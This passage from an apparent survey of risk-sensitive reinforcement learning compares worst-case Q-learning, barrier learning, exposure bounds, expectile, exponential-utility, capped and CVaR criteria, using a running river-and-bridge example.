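For expected cost, *Upper bounds on policy loss*, which adapts work by Singh and Yee from 1994, gives a limit on the damage that errors of a given size can do. Suppose no estimate is wrong by more than ε. The action with the lowest estimate can then be worse than the best action by at most 2ε, because the agent may have underestimated one by ε and overestimated the other by ε. It may repeat the mistake at every later step, so the total loss is at most:

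2ε + γ · 2ε + γ² · 2ε + … = 2ε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the loss can be 20 times the error. Suppose an agent must choose every day, forever, between a cost of 4 and a cost of 4.5. If it chooses the lower cost on all later days, today's two actions have discounted total costs of 40 and 40.5. Errors of just over 0.25 in opposite directions reverse their order. The agent then incurs 4.5 every day, for a total of 45 instead of 40. That loss of 5 is 20 times 0.25.

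The same bound holds for the worst case. The proof uses only one property of the average over next states, that it can't enlarge the largest loss among them, and a maximum has the same property. Littman and Szepesvári, citing Heger's paper, list the general result that nearly correct values give a nearly optimal policy in all generalised Markov decision processes.

The two criteria still respond differently to the same mistake. Suppose that setting out leads to a flooded river on one day in a hundred, and that the agent makes a bad choice there that adds 10 to its cost. The expected cost of setting out rises by 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09. If the flooded river is the worst place that setting out can lead to, the worst-case cost rises by 0.9 × 10 = 9. If somewhere else is worse by more than 10, the worst-case cost doesn't rise. An agent that minimises expected cost therefore needs good estimates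 in the states it visits often, while a worst-case agent needs them along its worst path, which it may rarely have seen.

### The same maximum applied to rewards

Six years after Heger's paper, Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, used almost the same update for a very different purpose. In their method, distributed Q-learning, several agents share one reward, and each agent keeps a table for its own actions only:

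q(s, a) ← max( q(s, a), r + γ · max_b q(s′, b) )

Here r is a reward, so higher is better. This agent remembers the best estimate it has met, whereas Heger's remembers the worst.

Optimism makes sense in a team because a poor result may be a teammate's fault. Suppose two robots carry a beam. They earn 10 if both take the short route, 6 if both take the long route, and nothing if they split up and drop it. Early on, the second robot takes the short route only one time in four. The first robot's average reward is then 2.5 for the short route and 4.5 for the long one, so an ordinary Q-learning robot takes the long route. The second robot learns to do the same, and they earn 6. With distributed Q-learning, each robot ignores the dropped beams and remembers 10 for the short route and 6 for the long one, so both learn to take the short route.

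This works when chance plays no part, so that a robot's results vary only because of what its teammates do. Each entry then rises to the reward the robot can get if the others act as well as possible, which they are learning to do. The starting values must again be low.

If chance does play a part, the agent treats a lucky outcome as guaranteed. At the river, the rewards are −1 for a safe crossing of the bridge, −100 for a collapse and −5 for the road. Both entries start at −1,000. After one safe crossing the bridge's entry is −1, and no collapse can lower it, because max(−1, −100) is −1. From then on the agent always chooses the bridge, even if it holds only once in a hundred crossings.

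Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) studied a compromise called lenience, in which agents overlook poor results early on, while their teammates are still learning, and count more of them later. This suits a team whose early failures come mostly from inexperience. At the river, an agent that overlooked the early collapses and later averaged all its results would settle on an estimate of about −1.99 for the bridge and would still prefer it to the road.

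## How many accidents must happen before the agent learns to avoid them?

At the river, a Q̂-learning agent that always takes the action with the lowest entry needs one collapse to learn to avoid the dangerous crossing. The first collapse happens on the 100th crossing on average, and has about a 50% chance of happening by the 69th. The chance of 50 crossings without a collapse is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

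| Chance of harm each time | Average tries up to the first harm | Tries for an even chance of harm | Chance of no harm in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 0.61 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.95 |

In every row the agent learns from a single accident, but that accident takes longer to happen when the harm is rarer. If a bridge collapses once in a million crossings, a robot that crosses it ten times a day for ten years has a 96% chance of not learning that the bridge is dangerous.

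One accident is a small loss only if the agent can use what it has learned. If the collapse destroys both the robot and its table, the next robot has to learn from scratch. A thousand robots with separate tables would need a thousand collapses, but if they shared a table, they could all switch to the road after the first. Heger's rule can't prevent that first collapse, so the agent would need some other source of caution to avoid it, such as a rule that treats untried actions as dangerous.

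### Counting exposure as well as harm

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, studied this question in a multi-armed bandit, a simple learning problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of several "arms", like the levers of slot machines, and no choice affects what happens later. In their version, where pulling an arm may cause harm, they counted how often the agent chose an unsafe arm and gave a method that keeps this count constant in the long run. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, call this count exposure and extend the work to Markov decision processes.

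Exposure is the number of times the agent pulls an unsafe arm, whether or not the pull causes harm, so each harmless crossing of the bridge adds one. After each pull, the agent receives a damage signal, which is 1 if the pull caused harm and 0 otherwise. Arm a causes harm with probability μₐ. In the strictest version of the problem, an arm is unsafe if μₐ is above zero, and the agent permanently drops an arm the first time it causes harm.

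An unsafe arm with harm rate μₐ takes 1/μₐ pulls on average to cause harm. The expected number of pulls of unsafe arms is therefore at most the sum of 1/μₐ over those arms. With harm rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, that comes to 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 pulls, three of which cause harm. The arm with the lowest harm rate accounts for 100 of them. The bound holds however the agent chooses among the arms that haven't yet caused harm. Adding safe arms doesn't change it, although the agent may then take longer to find the unsafe ones.

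In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent tries to find the arm with the highest average reward. Castellano and colleagues point out that its regret, the total reward it loses by not always choosing that arm, must grow without limit. A good arm can have a run of bad luck, so the agent must keep going back to arms that look worse. But a safe arm never causes harm, so a single harm is enough to show that an arm is unsafe.

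This relies on a damage signal that never gives a false alarm. A single false alarm permanently removes a safe arm, much as one false reading could ruin the road's entry in Heger's table.

Castellano and colleagues also consider a designer who tolerates a small rate of harm. One accident is then not enough reason to drop an arm, so the agent uses a sequential test that goes back to Wald. After each pull, it computes how likely the arm's record would be at the tolerated limit and at some lower rate that is clearly acceptable. It drops the arm when the first likelihood is at least 1/α times the second, where α is the highest acceptable chance of dropping an arm whose true rate is at or below the lower rate.

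Suppose the limit is 0.1, the lower rate is 0.05 and α is 0.05. The ratio must reach 20, so its logarithm must reach about 3.0. Each harm raises the logarithm by 0.69 and each safe pull lowers it by 0.054. For an arm with a harm rate just over 0.1, the average rise is about 0.021 per pull. The agent therefore needs roughly 145 to 180 pulls to drop the arm, and has 15 to 18 accidents in that time. It would probably never drop the bridge, because a harm rate of 0.01 is well below the limit.

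They simulated this test on 1,000 arms with a limit of 0.1 and true harm rates spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, so about half the arms were unsafe. A larger α reduced the exposure but made the agent discard more safe arms.

### Barrier learning

When one choice leads to another, an action can be unsafe without causing any harm itself. Setting out from home is unsafe if the road is closed, because the agent will then have to cross the bridge. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, proposed a method called barrier learning for this case. It keeps a mark for every state and action, separately from the estimates of reward. They use marks of 0 and −∞ because they maximise rewards. With the sign changed to suit costs, the marks are 0 for "no danger found yet" and ∞ for "unsafe", and the update is:

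B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + h + min_b B(s′, b)

Here h is ∞ if the step caused harm and 0 otherwise. All marks start at 0. An action's mark becomes ∞ if the action causes harm or leads to a state where every action is already marked ∞, and then stays ∞.

The agent chooses only among actions marked 0. It can run Q-learning at the same time to find which of these has the lowest average cost. In the house-and-river example, the agent marks the bridge as unsafe after the first collapse, while the road and setting out stay marked 0. If the road is closed, the agent marks setting out as unsafe the next time it reaches the river, and stays at home after that.

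For a process with finitely many states and actions, Castellano and colleagues proved that the agent finds every unsafe action in a finite expected number of samples, which is at most:

(L + 1) · |S||A| / ρ · log(|S||A| + 1)

|S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and log is the natural logarithm. ρ is a probability that no possible transition falls below, so it is small if any transition is rare. L is the lag, the largest number of steps the agent may have to wait before the harm from an unsafe action can show. The same formula limits the expected exposure, since the agent can't take more unsafe actions than it takes samples.

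The river example has one state, two actions, ρ = 0.01 and L = 1. The bound is 2 × 2 / 0.01 × log 3, or about 439 samples. The agent samples the bridge and the road equally often until the first collapse, so the exact average is 200 samples. On average, half of these are samples of the bridge, so the expected exposure is 100.

They call the bound "admittedly loose". It treats every transition as if it were as rare as the rarest one, and the proof analyses a slower method that has to find the unsafe states in order, starting with those closest to the harm. The proof also wrongly takes the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n to be less than log(n + 1), when it is always more. The bound still holds whenever L is at least 1, because there is enough slack elsewhere in the proof.

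A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes the agent can sample any action in any state at any time. With the road closed, such an agent could try setting out without having to cross the bridge afterwards. After each accident, it would mark a new action as unsafe and never sample it again, so the number of accidents could not exceed the number of actions that directly cause harm. An agent can sample this way in a simulator, where a collapse does no damage, but a robot that has walked to a real river can't leave the experiment when it finds that every action there is unsafe.

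### When is the worst-case cost zero?

Barrier learning and Heger's rule agree about which actions are safe if no cost is negative, γ is between 0 and 1 (exclusive), and every positive cost counts as harm. If an action is safe according to barrier learning's final marks, some policy can follow it without ever incurring a cost, so its worst-case cost is 0. Conversely, if an action's worst-case cost is 0, the action can't have a positive cost, and every state it can lead to has an action whose worst-case cost is also 0. The agent can keep choosing such actions forever and never cause harm. The true value Q̂*(s, a) is therefore 0 exactly when the true mark is 0.

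The two methods also learn this at the same speed. If both tables start at 0 and the methods get the same experiences, Heger's entry for an action rises above 0 when the action has a cost or leads to a state where every entry is already above 0. Barrier learning changes the action's mark to ∞ after exactly the same experiences. So the bound on samples also applies to Q̂-learning, if the agent samples in the same way and the aim is only to find out which actions can cause harm.

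The designer has to decide what counts as harm. At the river, even the road has a cost of 5, so if every cost counted as harm, both routes would count as unsafe. If only a collapse counts, and it is given a cost of 1, the worst-case cost is 1 for the bridge and 0 for the road.

This also solves the problem of damage that arrives 31 or more steps later, which discounting made too small to keep Heger's agent off the bridge. With a cost of 1 for harm and 0 for everything else, damage after 31 steps still has a value of 0.9³¹, or about 0.04. That is more than 0, so the agent takes the road.

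In return, barrier learning loses information about the size of the costs. Suppose the road is closed and there are two bridges that can collapse, one at a cost of 100 and the other at a cost of 10. Both are marked ∞, so the marks don't help the agent choose. With Heger's rule, which uses the full costs, the agent would choose the second bridge.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, keep part of this information by counting harms. Their minimal budget k*(s, a) is the smallest number of harms the agent must be prepared to accept after taking action a. It satisfies:

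k*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [d(s, a, s′) + min_b k*(s′, b)]

where d is 1 if that transition can cause harm and 0 if it can't. This has the form of Heger's equation with harm as the cost and γ = 1. A budget of 0 means that the action is safe, and two dangerous bridges in a row with no way round would need a budget of 2.

Like the worst-case equation without discounting, this one has many solutions. Starting from 0 and repeating the calculation leads to the smallest solution, which is the correct one. In *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024) studied a similar equation for safe and unsafe labels in deterministic systems. They found that every solution, except a single spurious one, describes a region where the agent can always avoid failure.

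A limit on the number of harms is stricter than a limit on their average. In one example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, going left earns a reward and causes one unit of harm, while going right ends the episode. An agent allowed at most 5 units of harm per episode goes left five times and then right. If the limit applies only to average harm per episode, the agent does best by going left with probability 5/6 each time. It then goes left at least six times, exceeding 5 units of harm, in about a third of episodes ((5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33).

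### Two million practice episodes

Castellano and colleagues tested barrier learning on a simulated robot in a 5-by-5 square with an obstacle in the middle. The robot moved at a constant speed and chose a new heading every half second. Hitting the obstacle or an outer wall counted as harm. They divided each position coordinate into 21 values, and the heading and action into 8 each, giving a table of 28,224 entries.

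The robot first learned the marks over two million episodes. Each began in a random state and ended after a collision or 100 steps, and the robot chose at random among the actions not yet marked as unsafe. A Q-learning agent then used the marks while it learned to reach a goal on the other side of the square. It reached the goal in all 100 test runs. An ordinary Q-learning agent reached it in 49, both after 20,000 episodes of training and after 50,000. When both agents succeeded, the one with the marks was usually faster, although it kept further away from the obstacle.

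The margin may be wide because the table is coarse. A cell is about 0.24 across, so one collision from its near edge can rule out the same action in the rest of the cell.

This experiment shows that the marks help an agent learn the task, but the comparison leaves out the two million extra episodes used to learn the marks. That is 40 times the ordinary agent's longest training period. Each collision from an unmarked action marks a new entry, so a robot that took only unmarked actions could collide at most 28,224 times. That many collisions would still be expensive with real robots.

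### Is it easier to find the safe actions than the best ones?

The agent has to see harm only once to show that an action is unsafe, but it has to estimate how often each outcome occurs to rank actions by average cost. If it crosses the river bridge 459 times, it has a 99% chance of seeing at least one collapse. It needs about 64,000 crossings to estimate the bridge's average cost to within 0.1 with the same confidence, and four times as many to halve that error.

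Castellano and colleagues compare barrier learning with a method for finding a policy within ε of the best. Ignoring logarithms, barrier learning needs about (L + 1)|S||A| / ρ samples, and the other method needs about |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²). They call barrier learning "much more efficient" because its sample count doesn't depend on ε or the discount factor γ.

But the second figure doesn't depend on ρ. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and individual costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the cited method needs about 100,000 samples for each state and action. With L = 1, barrier learning needs more than that if the rarest transition has a probability below about one in 50,000. An agent looking for a nearly best policy can ignore an event that rare because it hardly changes the average cost, but an agent looking for every unsafe action has to wait until it happens. Barrier learning's advantage is therefore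 largest when harm is fairly common, and it disappears for the very rare accidents that make average cost a poor guide to safety.

The first method produces a list of safe actions, and the agent still has to learn which of them is best, although it has fewer to search. The second produces a policy that is nearly optimal on average but may be unsafe.

### Worst Path reinforcement learning

An agent takes longer to learn about a danger if it must first travel to it. Du, Wang and Huang analyse this case in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where they call it Worst Path reinforcement learning and credit its objective to Heger. They treat this objective as the limit of iterated conditional value at risk, a softer criterion that averages over a worst fraction of the next states at every step.

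The agent acts in undiscounted episodes of H steps, always from the same starting state. Du and colleagues maximise the lowest possible total reward, which is the same as minimising the highest possible total cost if costs are negative rewards. In their method, MaxWP, the agent records which states have followed each action. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step, adding each action's cost to the highest value among the recorded next states. It then follows the actions with the lowest totals and adds any new transitions to the record.

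The record may be missing some possible next states, but it never contains an impossible one. The values can therefore be too low but never too high, as in a Q̂-learning table whose initial values are low enough. As a result, the agent doesn't need to explore deliberately, because it keeps choosing an action that looks better than it is until the missing outcome occurs.

Du and colleagues measure regret by adding up, over all episodes, how much higher the worst-case cost of the agent's policy is than the lowest achievable one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total is at most of the order of:

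the sum over all (s, a) of H / (v(s, a) · p(s, a)) · log(|S||A| / δ)

Here p(s, a) is the probability of the rarest next state after taking action a in state s, and v(s, a) is the smallest probability of reaching s and taking a during an episode, among all policies that can do so. The bound doesn't depend on the number of episodes, so the regret stops growing once the agent has found the transitions that matter. They also prove a lower bound with the same 1 / (v · p), but without the factor H and with the largest term in place of the sum. So in general, no method can avoid the dependence on rare visits and rare transitions.

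In the river example, the worst cost is 95 higher for the bridge than for the road. If the agent reaches the river every day, it makes 100 crossings on average up to the first collapse, for a total regret of 9,500. If it reaches the river on only one day in ten, and the other days cost nothing, it still makes 100 crossings on average, but they take 1,000 days. The worst cost of its policy is 95 too high on each of those days, so the regret is 95,000. Regret in this sense is very different from money lost, since the bridge still has the lower average cost.

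Although the regret stays finite, the agent can't tell when it has stopped growing. Du and colleagues leave open how an agent could decide that its policy is good enough and stop learning. An agent that estimates an average can calculate a margin of error, which shrinks with more data. Du and colleagues explain that the agent can't do this for a worst case, because one unseen outcome can change the worst case completely.

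A designer who knows a lower limit on the probability of every possible outcome can avoid this problem. If every possible outcome at the river has a probability of at least 0.01, an agent that has made 459 safe crossings can call the bridge safe with at most a 1% risk of missing a possible collapse. If the designer has the limit wrong and the true probability of a collapse is 0.001, that risk is 63%.

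## Is the worst case too cautious, and how can it be softened?

The worst-case criterion ignores probabilities, so a harm that happens once in a million tries counts as much as one that happens every time. In 2002 Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier objected that the criterion is usually too restrictive.

The worst-case criterion can also make the agent reckless. Suppose a landslide hits the road on one trip in a million and raises the cost of that trip to 110. That exceeds the bridge's worst cost of 100, so the worst-case agent takes the bridge, although serious damage is 10,000 times more likely there. The criterion doesn't help when every choice can end in the same disaster. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) describes a grid of squares in which all policies have the same worst outcome.

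One reply is that good outcomes can't make up for some harms. Neuneier and Mihatsch (1999) accept in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that an agent should avoid some disastrous outcomes even if they are very rare. If a robot kills someone, that person gains nothing from the thousands of crossings that went well. A small probability per try can also add up. If 10,000 robots each take an action 100 times a day, a one-in-a-million harm happens about once a day.

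This is a good reason to give bad outcomes more weight than the average does, but not to ignore probabilities. Several methods lie between using the average and using only the worst case.

### Blending the average with the worst case

The simplest compromise is to keep two tables, one from Q-learning and one from Heger's rule. Malfaz and Salichs do this and combine the entries using a "daring factor" β between 0 and 1. With the signs changed from rewards to costs, the agent chooses the action with the lowest value of:

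β · Q(s, a) + (1 − β) · Q̂(s, a), if Q̂(s, a) is at least L

Q(s, a), otherwise

L is a threshold that the designer chooses. If an action's worst cost is below L, the agent considers only its average.

Suppose L is 50. The road's value is 5, and the bridge's value is β · 1.99 + (1 − β) · 100. The agent takes the road if β is below about 0.97, so giving the worst case about 3% of the weight is enough to change the decision.

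Making the collapse rarer hardly changes this. If its probability were one in a million, the bridge's average cost would be 1.0001 and the agent would take the road for any β below 0.96. The blend gives the worst case less weight, but a very rare collapse still counts almost as much as a fairly common one.

Malfaz and Salichs say that their method is the same as Heger's when β is 0, but their formula makes this true only for actions whose worst cost reaches the threshold L. Suppose a ferry costs 40 on one trip in ten and nothing otherwise. With L = 50 and β = 0, their agent values the ferry at its average cost of 4 and takes it, while Heger's agent values it at its worst cost of 40 and takes the road. If the ferry's worst cost rose to 50, its average would rise only to 5, but their agent would value it at 50.

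They tested the method on a simulated agent in a text-based game. The agent became hungry, thirsty and weak, and could find food, water and medicine to satisfy each need separately. It could also drink an elixir that satisfied all three needs at once with probability 0.95 and poisoned the agent with probability 0.05, raising each need by 4. The reward was the change in the agent's wellbeing, which was 100 minus the sum of the three needs, so a poisoning gave a reward of −12.

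The agent spent 45,000 steps learning both tables. It then stopped learning and acted on the blended values, with a lower β every 5,000 steps. Malfaz and Salichs report these counts:

| β | Times the agent drank the elixir | Poisonings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 68 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The number of times the agent drank the elixir is more informative than the number of poisonings, because there were so few poisonings. At β = 0.8 the agent drank less than a third as much as at β = 1 but was poisoned just as often. It kept drinking at 0.8 because the values of water and the elixir were very close when it was thirsty. When it was hungry, it already preferred food.

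The results come from a single trial, and Malfaz and Salichs chose the threshold after several experiments. The agent also drank poison repeatedly while it was learning, and survived because nothing in the game could kill it. The experiment shows that β can control how willing the agent is to take a known risk, but it gives little evidence about which β would work elsewhere.

Keeping two tables lets the designer change β at any time without retraining the agent. But the tables are based on different assumptions about what the agent will do next. In the house-and-river example, setting out has a cost of 1.79 in the average table, which is based on the agent taking the bridge, and 4.5 in the worst-case table, which is based on it taking the road. With β = 0.5 and no threshold, the blended value is 3.15. That is less than the cost of 4 for staying at home, so the agent sets out. At the river,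 the bridge's blended value is about 51, so the agent takes the road, for a discounted total cost of 4.5.

Both outcomes are certain, so the agent would have done better by either criterion to stay at home. It could avoid the mistake by learning the average and worst costs of the blended policy it actually follows. But those costs depend on β, so it would have to relearn them whenever the designer changed β.

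### Giving bad surprises more weight

Neuneier and Mihatsch use one table and change how the agent learns from surprises. The surprise is the difference between the one-step estimate and the old entry:

δ = c + γ · min_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

In terms of costs, a positive δ is bad news and a negative δ is good news. The update is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (1 + κ) · δ, if δ is positive

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (1 − κ) · δ, otherwise

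The parameter κ lies between −1 and 1. At 0, the rule is ordinary Q-learning. At 0.5, bad surprises count three times as much as good ones, and at 0.9 they count 19 times as much. Negative values make the agent seek risk.

With suitably shrinking learning rates, the bridge's entry settles at the value v where the upward and downward pulls balance:

(1 + κ) · 0.01 · (100 − v) = (1 − κ) · 0.99 · (v − 1)

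This gives the bridge a value of 1.99 when κ is 0, 3.91 when it is 0.5, 16.9 when it is 0.9 and 67.1 when it is 0.99. An agent that already knows the road's cost makes no prediction errors there, so the road's value remains 5. The agent switches from the bridge to the road once κ exceeds about 0.61.

At that point, bad surprises count 4.2 times as much as good ones. This is the same as multiplying the odds of a collapse by 4.2, which raises its probability from 1% to about 4%, and then taking an ordinary average. Shen and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study a more general family of rules that apply a utility function to the surprise, and also find that these rules effectively change the probabilities of the process as well as its rewards.

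Statisticians call the balance point v an expectile. The ordinary average minimises the average squared error, and an expectile minimises the same error but gives more weight to outcomes on one side of it. As κ approaches 1, the expectile rises smoothly from the average towards the highest possible cost. At κ = 1, good surprises have no effect, so an entry can only rise, as in Q̂-learning, although it may rise in several steps rather than one.

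If κ is below 1, an entry can also fall, so the agent can recover from some mistakes that would be permanent under Heger's rule. Suppose κ = 0.7 and the learning rate is fixed at 0.01. A false reading of 1,000 raises the road's entry from 5 to about 22. Roughly 840 normal trips would bring it back below the bridge's settled value of 6.4, but only if the agent keeps trying the road.

Under the softer rule, the agent also has more accidents before it stops using the bridge. Suppose, with the same settings, that the bridge's entry starts at 1 and every hundredth crossing ends in a collapse. Each collapse raises the entry, and the safe crossings in between lower it again. The entry passes 5 only after the fourth collapse, whereas Heger's agent stops using the bridge after the first.

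Choosing κ is also difficult. Geibel and Wysotzki note that there is no explicit formula for its effect on the values. We can work out the effect by hand in the river example, but in a long task the agent applies the weights at every step, so a designer who wants a particular balance between average cost and safety may have to find κ by trial and error. Malfaz and Salichs add that each new κ requires a new round of learning.

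### Exponential utility

A more established approach transforms the total cost instead of the surprises. Coraluppi and Marcus (1998), in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*, trace an early version to a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson. The agent minimises:

(1/λ) · log E[exp(λ · total cost)]

Here E is the expected value, and λ sets how much extra weight high costs get. A cautious agent has λ above zero. The exponential magnifies large costs before the averaging, and the logarithm converts the result back to the original units, so a cost that is certain to be 5 still has a value of 5.

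The bridge's value is 2.7 at λ = 0.01, 18.5 at λ = 0.05 and 54 at λ = 0.1. The agent switches to the road at about λ = 0.0245. If the designer measured costs in cents instead of dollars, λ would have to be 100 times smaller for the agent to make the same choices.

The formula approaches the worst case when λ is very large, and is approximately the average plus λ/2 times the variance when λ is close to zero. This approximation is poor for rare disasters. The variance of the bridge's cost is about 97, so the approximation predicts a switch at λ = 0.062, two and a half times the correct figure. Variance treats costs far above the average the same as costs equally far below it, while the exponential gives extra weight to the high ones.

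Exponentials can also grow too large for the standard number format that most programs use. For example, with λ = 1, a total cost of 1,000 becomes a number with 435 digits.

With discounting, the agent's caution fades during the task. A cost that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ before the exponential is applied. This affects the choice in the same way as multiplying λ by γᵗ. Suppose λ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9. If the agent plans from the start, it takes the road at a river six steps away but the bridge at a river seven steps away, because the effective λ there is only 0.024. Coraluppi and Marcus describe alternatives that discount outside the logarithm, so the agent can follow the same rule at every step.

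They also found that a higher λ doesn't always give a sensible compromise between the average and the worst case. In their example, the agent chooses among three actions:

| Action | Possible costs | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or 2, with probability 0.5 each | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.01, 1.01 or 2.01, with probabilities 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| C | always 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

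With λ = 0.1, the agent chooses B, although A has both a lower average cost and a lower worst cost. This choice is reasonable if the designer cares how often bad results occur, because A costs 2 half the time and B almost never does. The example counts against exponential utility only if the designer cares about nothing but the average and the worst case.

### Capping the worst cost

Coraluppi and Marcus propose a mixed criterion for a designer who does care only about those two figures. The agent picks the policy with the lowest average cost among those whose worst cost is no higher than a chosen limit. At the river, a limit of 100 or more allows the bridge, while a limit of at least 5 but below 100 leaves only the road. No policy meets a limit below 5.

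The method is more useful when the agent makes several decisions. Suppose it has to cross the river twice, costs aren't discounted, and the limit on the total cost is 150. It can take the bridge the first time. If the bridge holds, the cost so far is 1, and the agent can take the bridge again because the total can't exceed 101. If the bridge collapses, the cost so far is 100, and the agent has to take the road the second time to stay within the limit.

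| Policy | Average total | Worst total |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge both times | 3.98 | 200 |
| Bridge, then road only after a collapse | 4.01 | 105 |
| Road both times | 10 | 10 |

The middle policy almost halves the worst total while adding only 0.03 to the average. A fixed choice of route for each crossing can't achieve this. The agent has to remember its total cost so far, so a table with one entry per state and action isn't enough. Coraluppi and Marcus show how to include this total in the calculation, but the resulting policy is harder to compute than the exponential-utility policy.

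No other policy has both a lower average cost and a lower worst cost, and raising the limit never raises the average. Like Heger's agent, this one gains nothing by choosing at random. But the original objection still applies to the cap, because a one-in-a-million chance of a cost of 101 still breaks a limit of 100.

### Capping the probability of harm

Geibel and Wysotzki limit how likely a disaster is instead of how much it costs. They label some states as error states, such as a chemical plant exploding, and define the risk of a policy as the probability of ever reaching one. The agent looks for the highest-reward policy whose risk is within a limit ω.

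Keeping risk separate from reward avoids counting an explosion in a plant's yield, which seems inappropriate when human lives are at stake. A large penalty for error states would also make the agent avoid them, but the designer wouldn't know how likely the agent still was to reach them.

The agent can learn the risk much as it learns costs. It receives a signal of 1 when it reaches an error state and 0 otherwise, and adds up these signals without discounting them. Since an error state ends the task, the total is either 1 or 0, and its average is the probability of reaching an error state.

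The agent multiplies its ordinary cost by a weight ξ and adds the risk. It starts with ξ = 0, so only the risk matters, and raises ξ until the risk would exceed ω. Suppose the collapse is an error state, and the ordinary cost is 1 for the bridge and 5 for the road. The bridge's combined value is ξ + 0.01, and the road's is 5ξ. The agent prefers the road until ξ reaches 0.0025. If ω is 0.005, it has to stop raising ξ there, because the bridge's risk of 0.01 exceeds ω.

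That limit would still allow the agent to toss a coin and take the bridge half the time, with a risk of 0.005 and an average ordinary cost of 3 instead of 5. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that the best policy may be random in this way, but their algorithm looks for policies that always make the same choice in the same state.

They applied it to a tank that feeds a distillation column and receives liquid at an unpredictable rate. The agent had to hold the outflow steady and, apart from a permitted chance of failure, keep the tank's level and concentrations within set ranges. They report that the method succeeded, and it doesn't need some of the restrictive assumptions of an earlier solution.

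The limit applies to the whole task, so the designer has to decide how long a task is. A risk of 0.01 per crossing gives a 63% chance of at least one collapse in 100 crossings. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a risk of about one in 10,000 per crossing. If the robot keeps crossing forever at any fixed risk, an accident is certain.

The method also treats all error states alike. A collapse that costs 100 and one that costs 100,000 have the same risk if they are equally likely. Heger's 1994 paper contains a softer criterion with a similar weakness. As Geibel and Wysotzki describe it, the agent takes the worst case after ignoring bad outcomes whose total probability is below a chosen level. With a level of 0.02, the agent ignores the collapse and gives the bridge a value of 1, however much damage the collapse does.

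### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction q of outcomes, where we choose q. It accounts for both the probability and the size of bad outcomes. CVaR is the ordinary average when q is 1 and approaches the worst case as q approaches zero.

For the bridge, the worst 5% of crossings consist of the 1% that end in a collapse and another 4% that cost 1. Their average is (0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = 20.8. For any q of at least 0.01, the same calculation gives:

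CVaR of the bridge = 1 + 0.99/q

The road's CVaR is always 5, so the agent takes the road if q is below about 25%. This agent responds to the size of the damage, unlike one that ignores a fixed fraction of bad outcomes. If a collapse cost 1,000, the CVaR for the worst 5% would be about 201.

On a longer path, the result depends on whether the agent applies CVaR once to the total cost or again at every step. Suppose it must cross ten such bridges in a row, without discounting. The worst possible total cost is 1,000, the average is 19.9, and the average over the worst 5% of whole trips is about 118. If the agent calculates CVaR separately at each bridge, as in the iterated version that Du and colleagues studied, the total is 208. It then prepares for bad luck at every bridge, although bad luck at all ten is extremely unlikely.

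Recent methods limit the CVaR of the cost while the agent maximises a separate reward. One of them, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), uses neural networks instead of a table. An actor chooses the actions, and critics predict their future reward and cost. The cost critic predicts a whole distribution of total costs, from which the method calculates CVaR. During training, the method gives cost more weight when its CVaR is above the limit and less when it is below. Despite the name, the agent doesn't plan for the single worst outcome unless q is close to zero.

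*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) tested WCSAC in a maze much like the river. A short path cost 2 without a guard and 20 with one, and a long path always cost 4. The limit was 5, and q was 0.05. A guard was present on 10% of trips, so the short path cost 3.8 on average, within the limit, but its CVaR was 20. The agent should therefore have taken the long path.

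WCSAC learned to do so in only 30% of runs. When the guard was present on 15% of trips, it succeeded in 60% of runs. In the failed runs, the agent often took neither path and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues think the agent overestimated the cost of the long path and explored too little to correct the mistake. An ordinary agent that limited only the average cost took the short path every time.

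Their own method, optimistic risk-averse actor-critic (ORAC), uses more optimistic estimates while exploring. It trains several critics and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. When choosing what to explore, it raises the estimated reward and lowers the estimated cost in proportion to that disagreement. In ten runs per setting, ORAC found the long path eight times with the rarer guard and all ten times with the more common one. The researchers had added a small bonus in the maze to encourage agents to explore that path.

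The results in larger tests were less clear. In a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the ordinary agent earned a reward of 35.1 at an average cost of 15.5, which exceeded its own limit. With q = 0.5, WCSAC earned 33.8 at an average cost of 5.0 and ORAC earned 34.2 at 4.9, and both met the CVaR limit. In a harder task with moving obstacles, ORAC met the CVaR limit at q = 0.5 but WCSAC didn't, and neither met it at q = 0.25.

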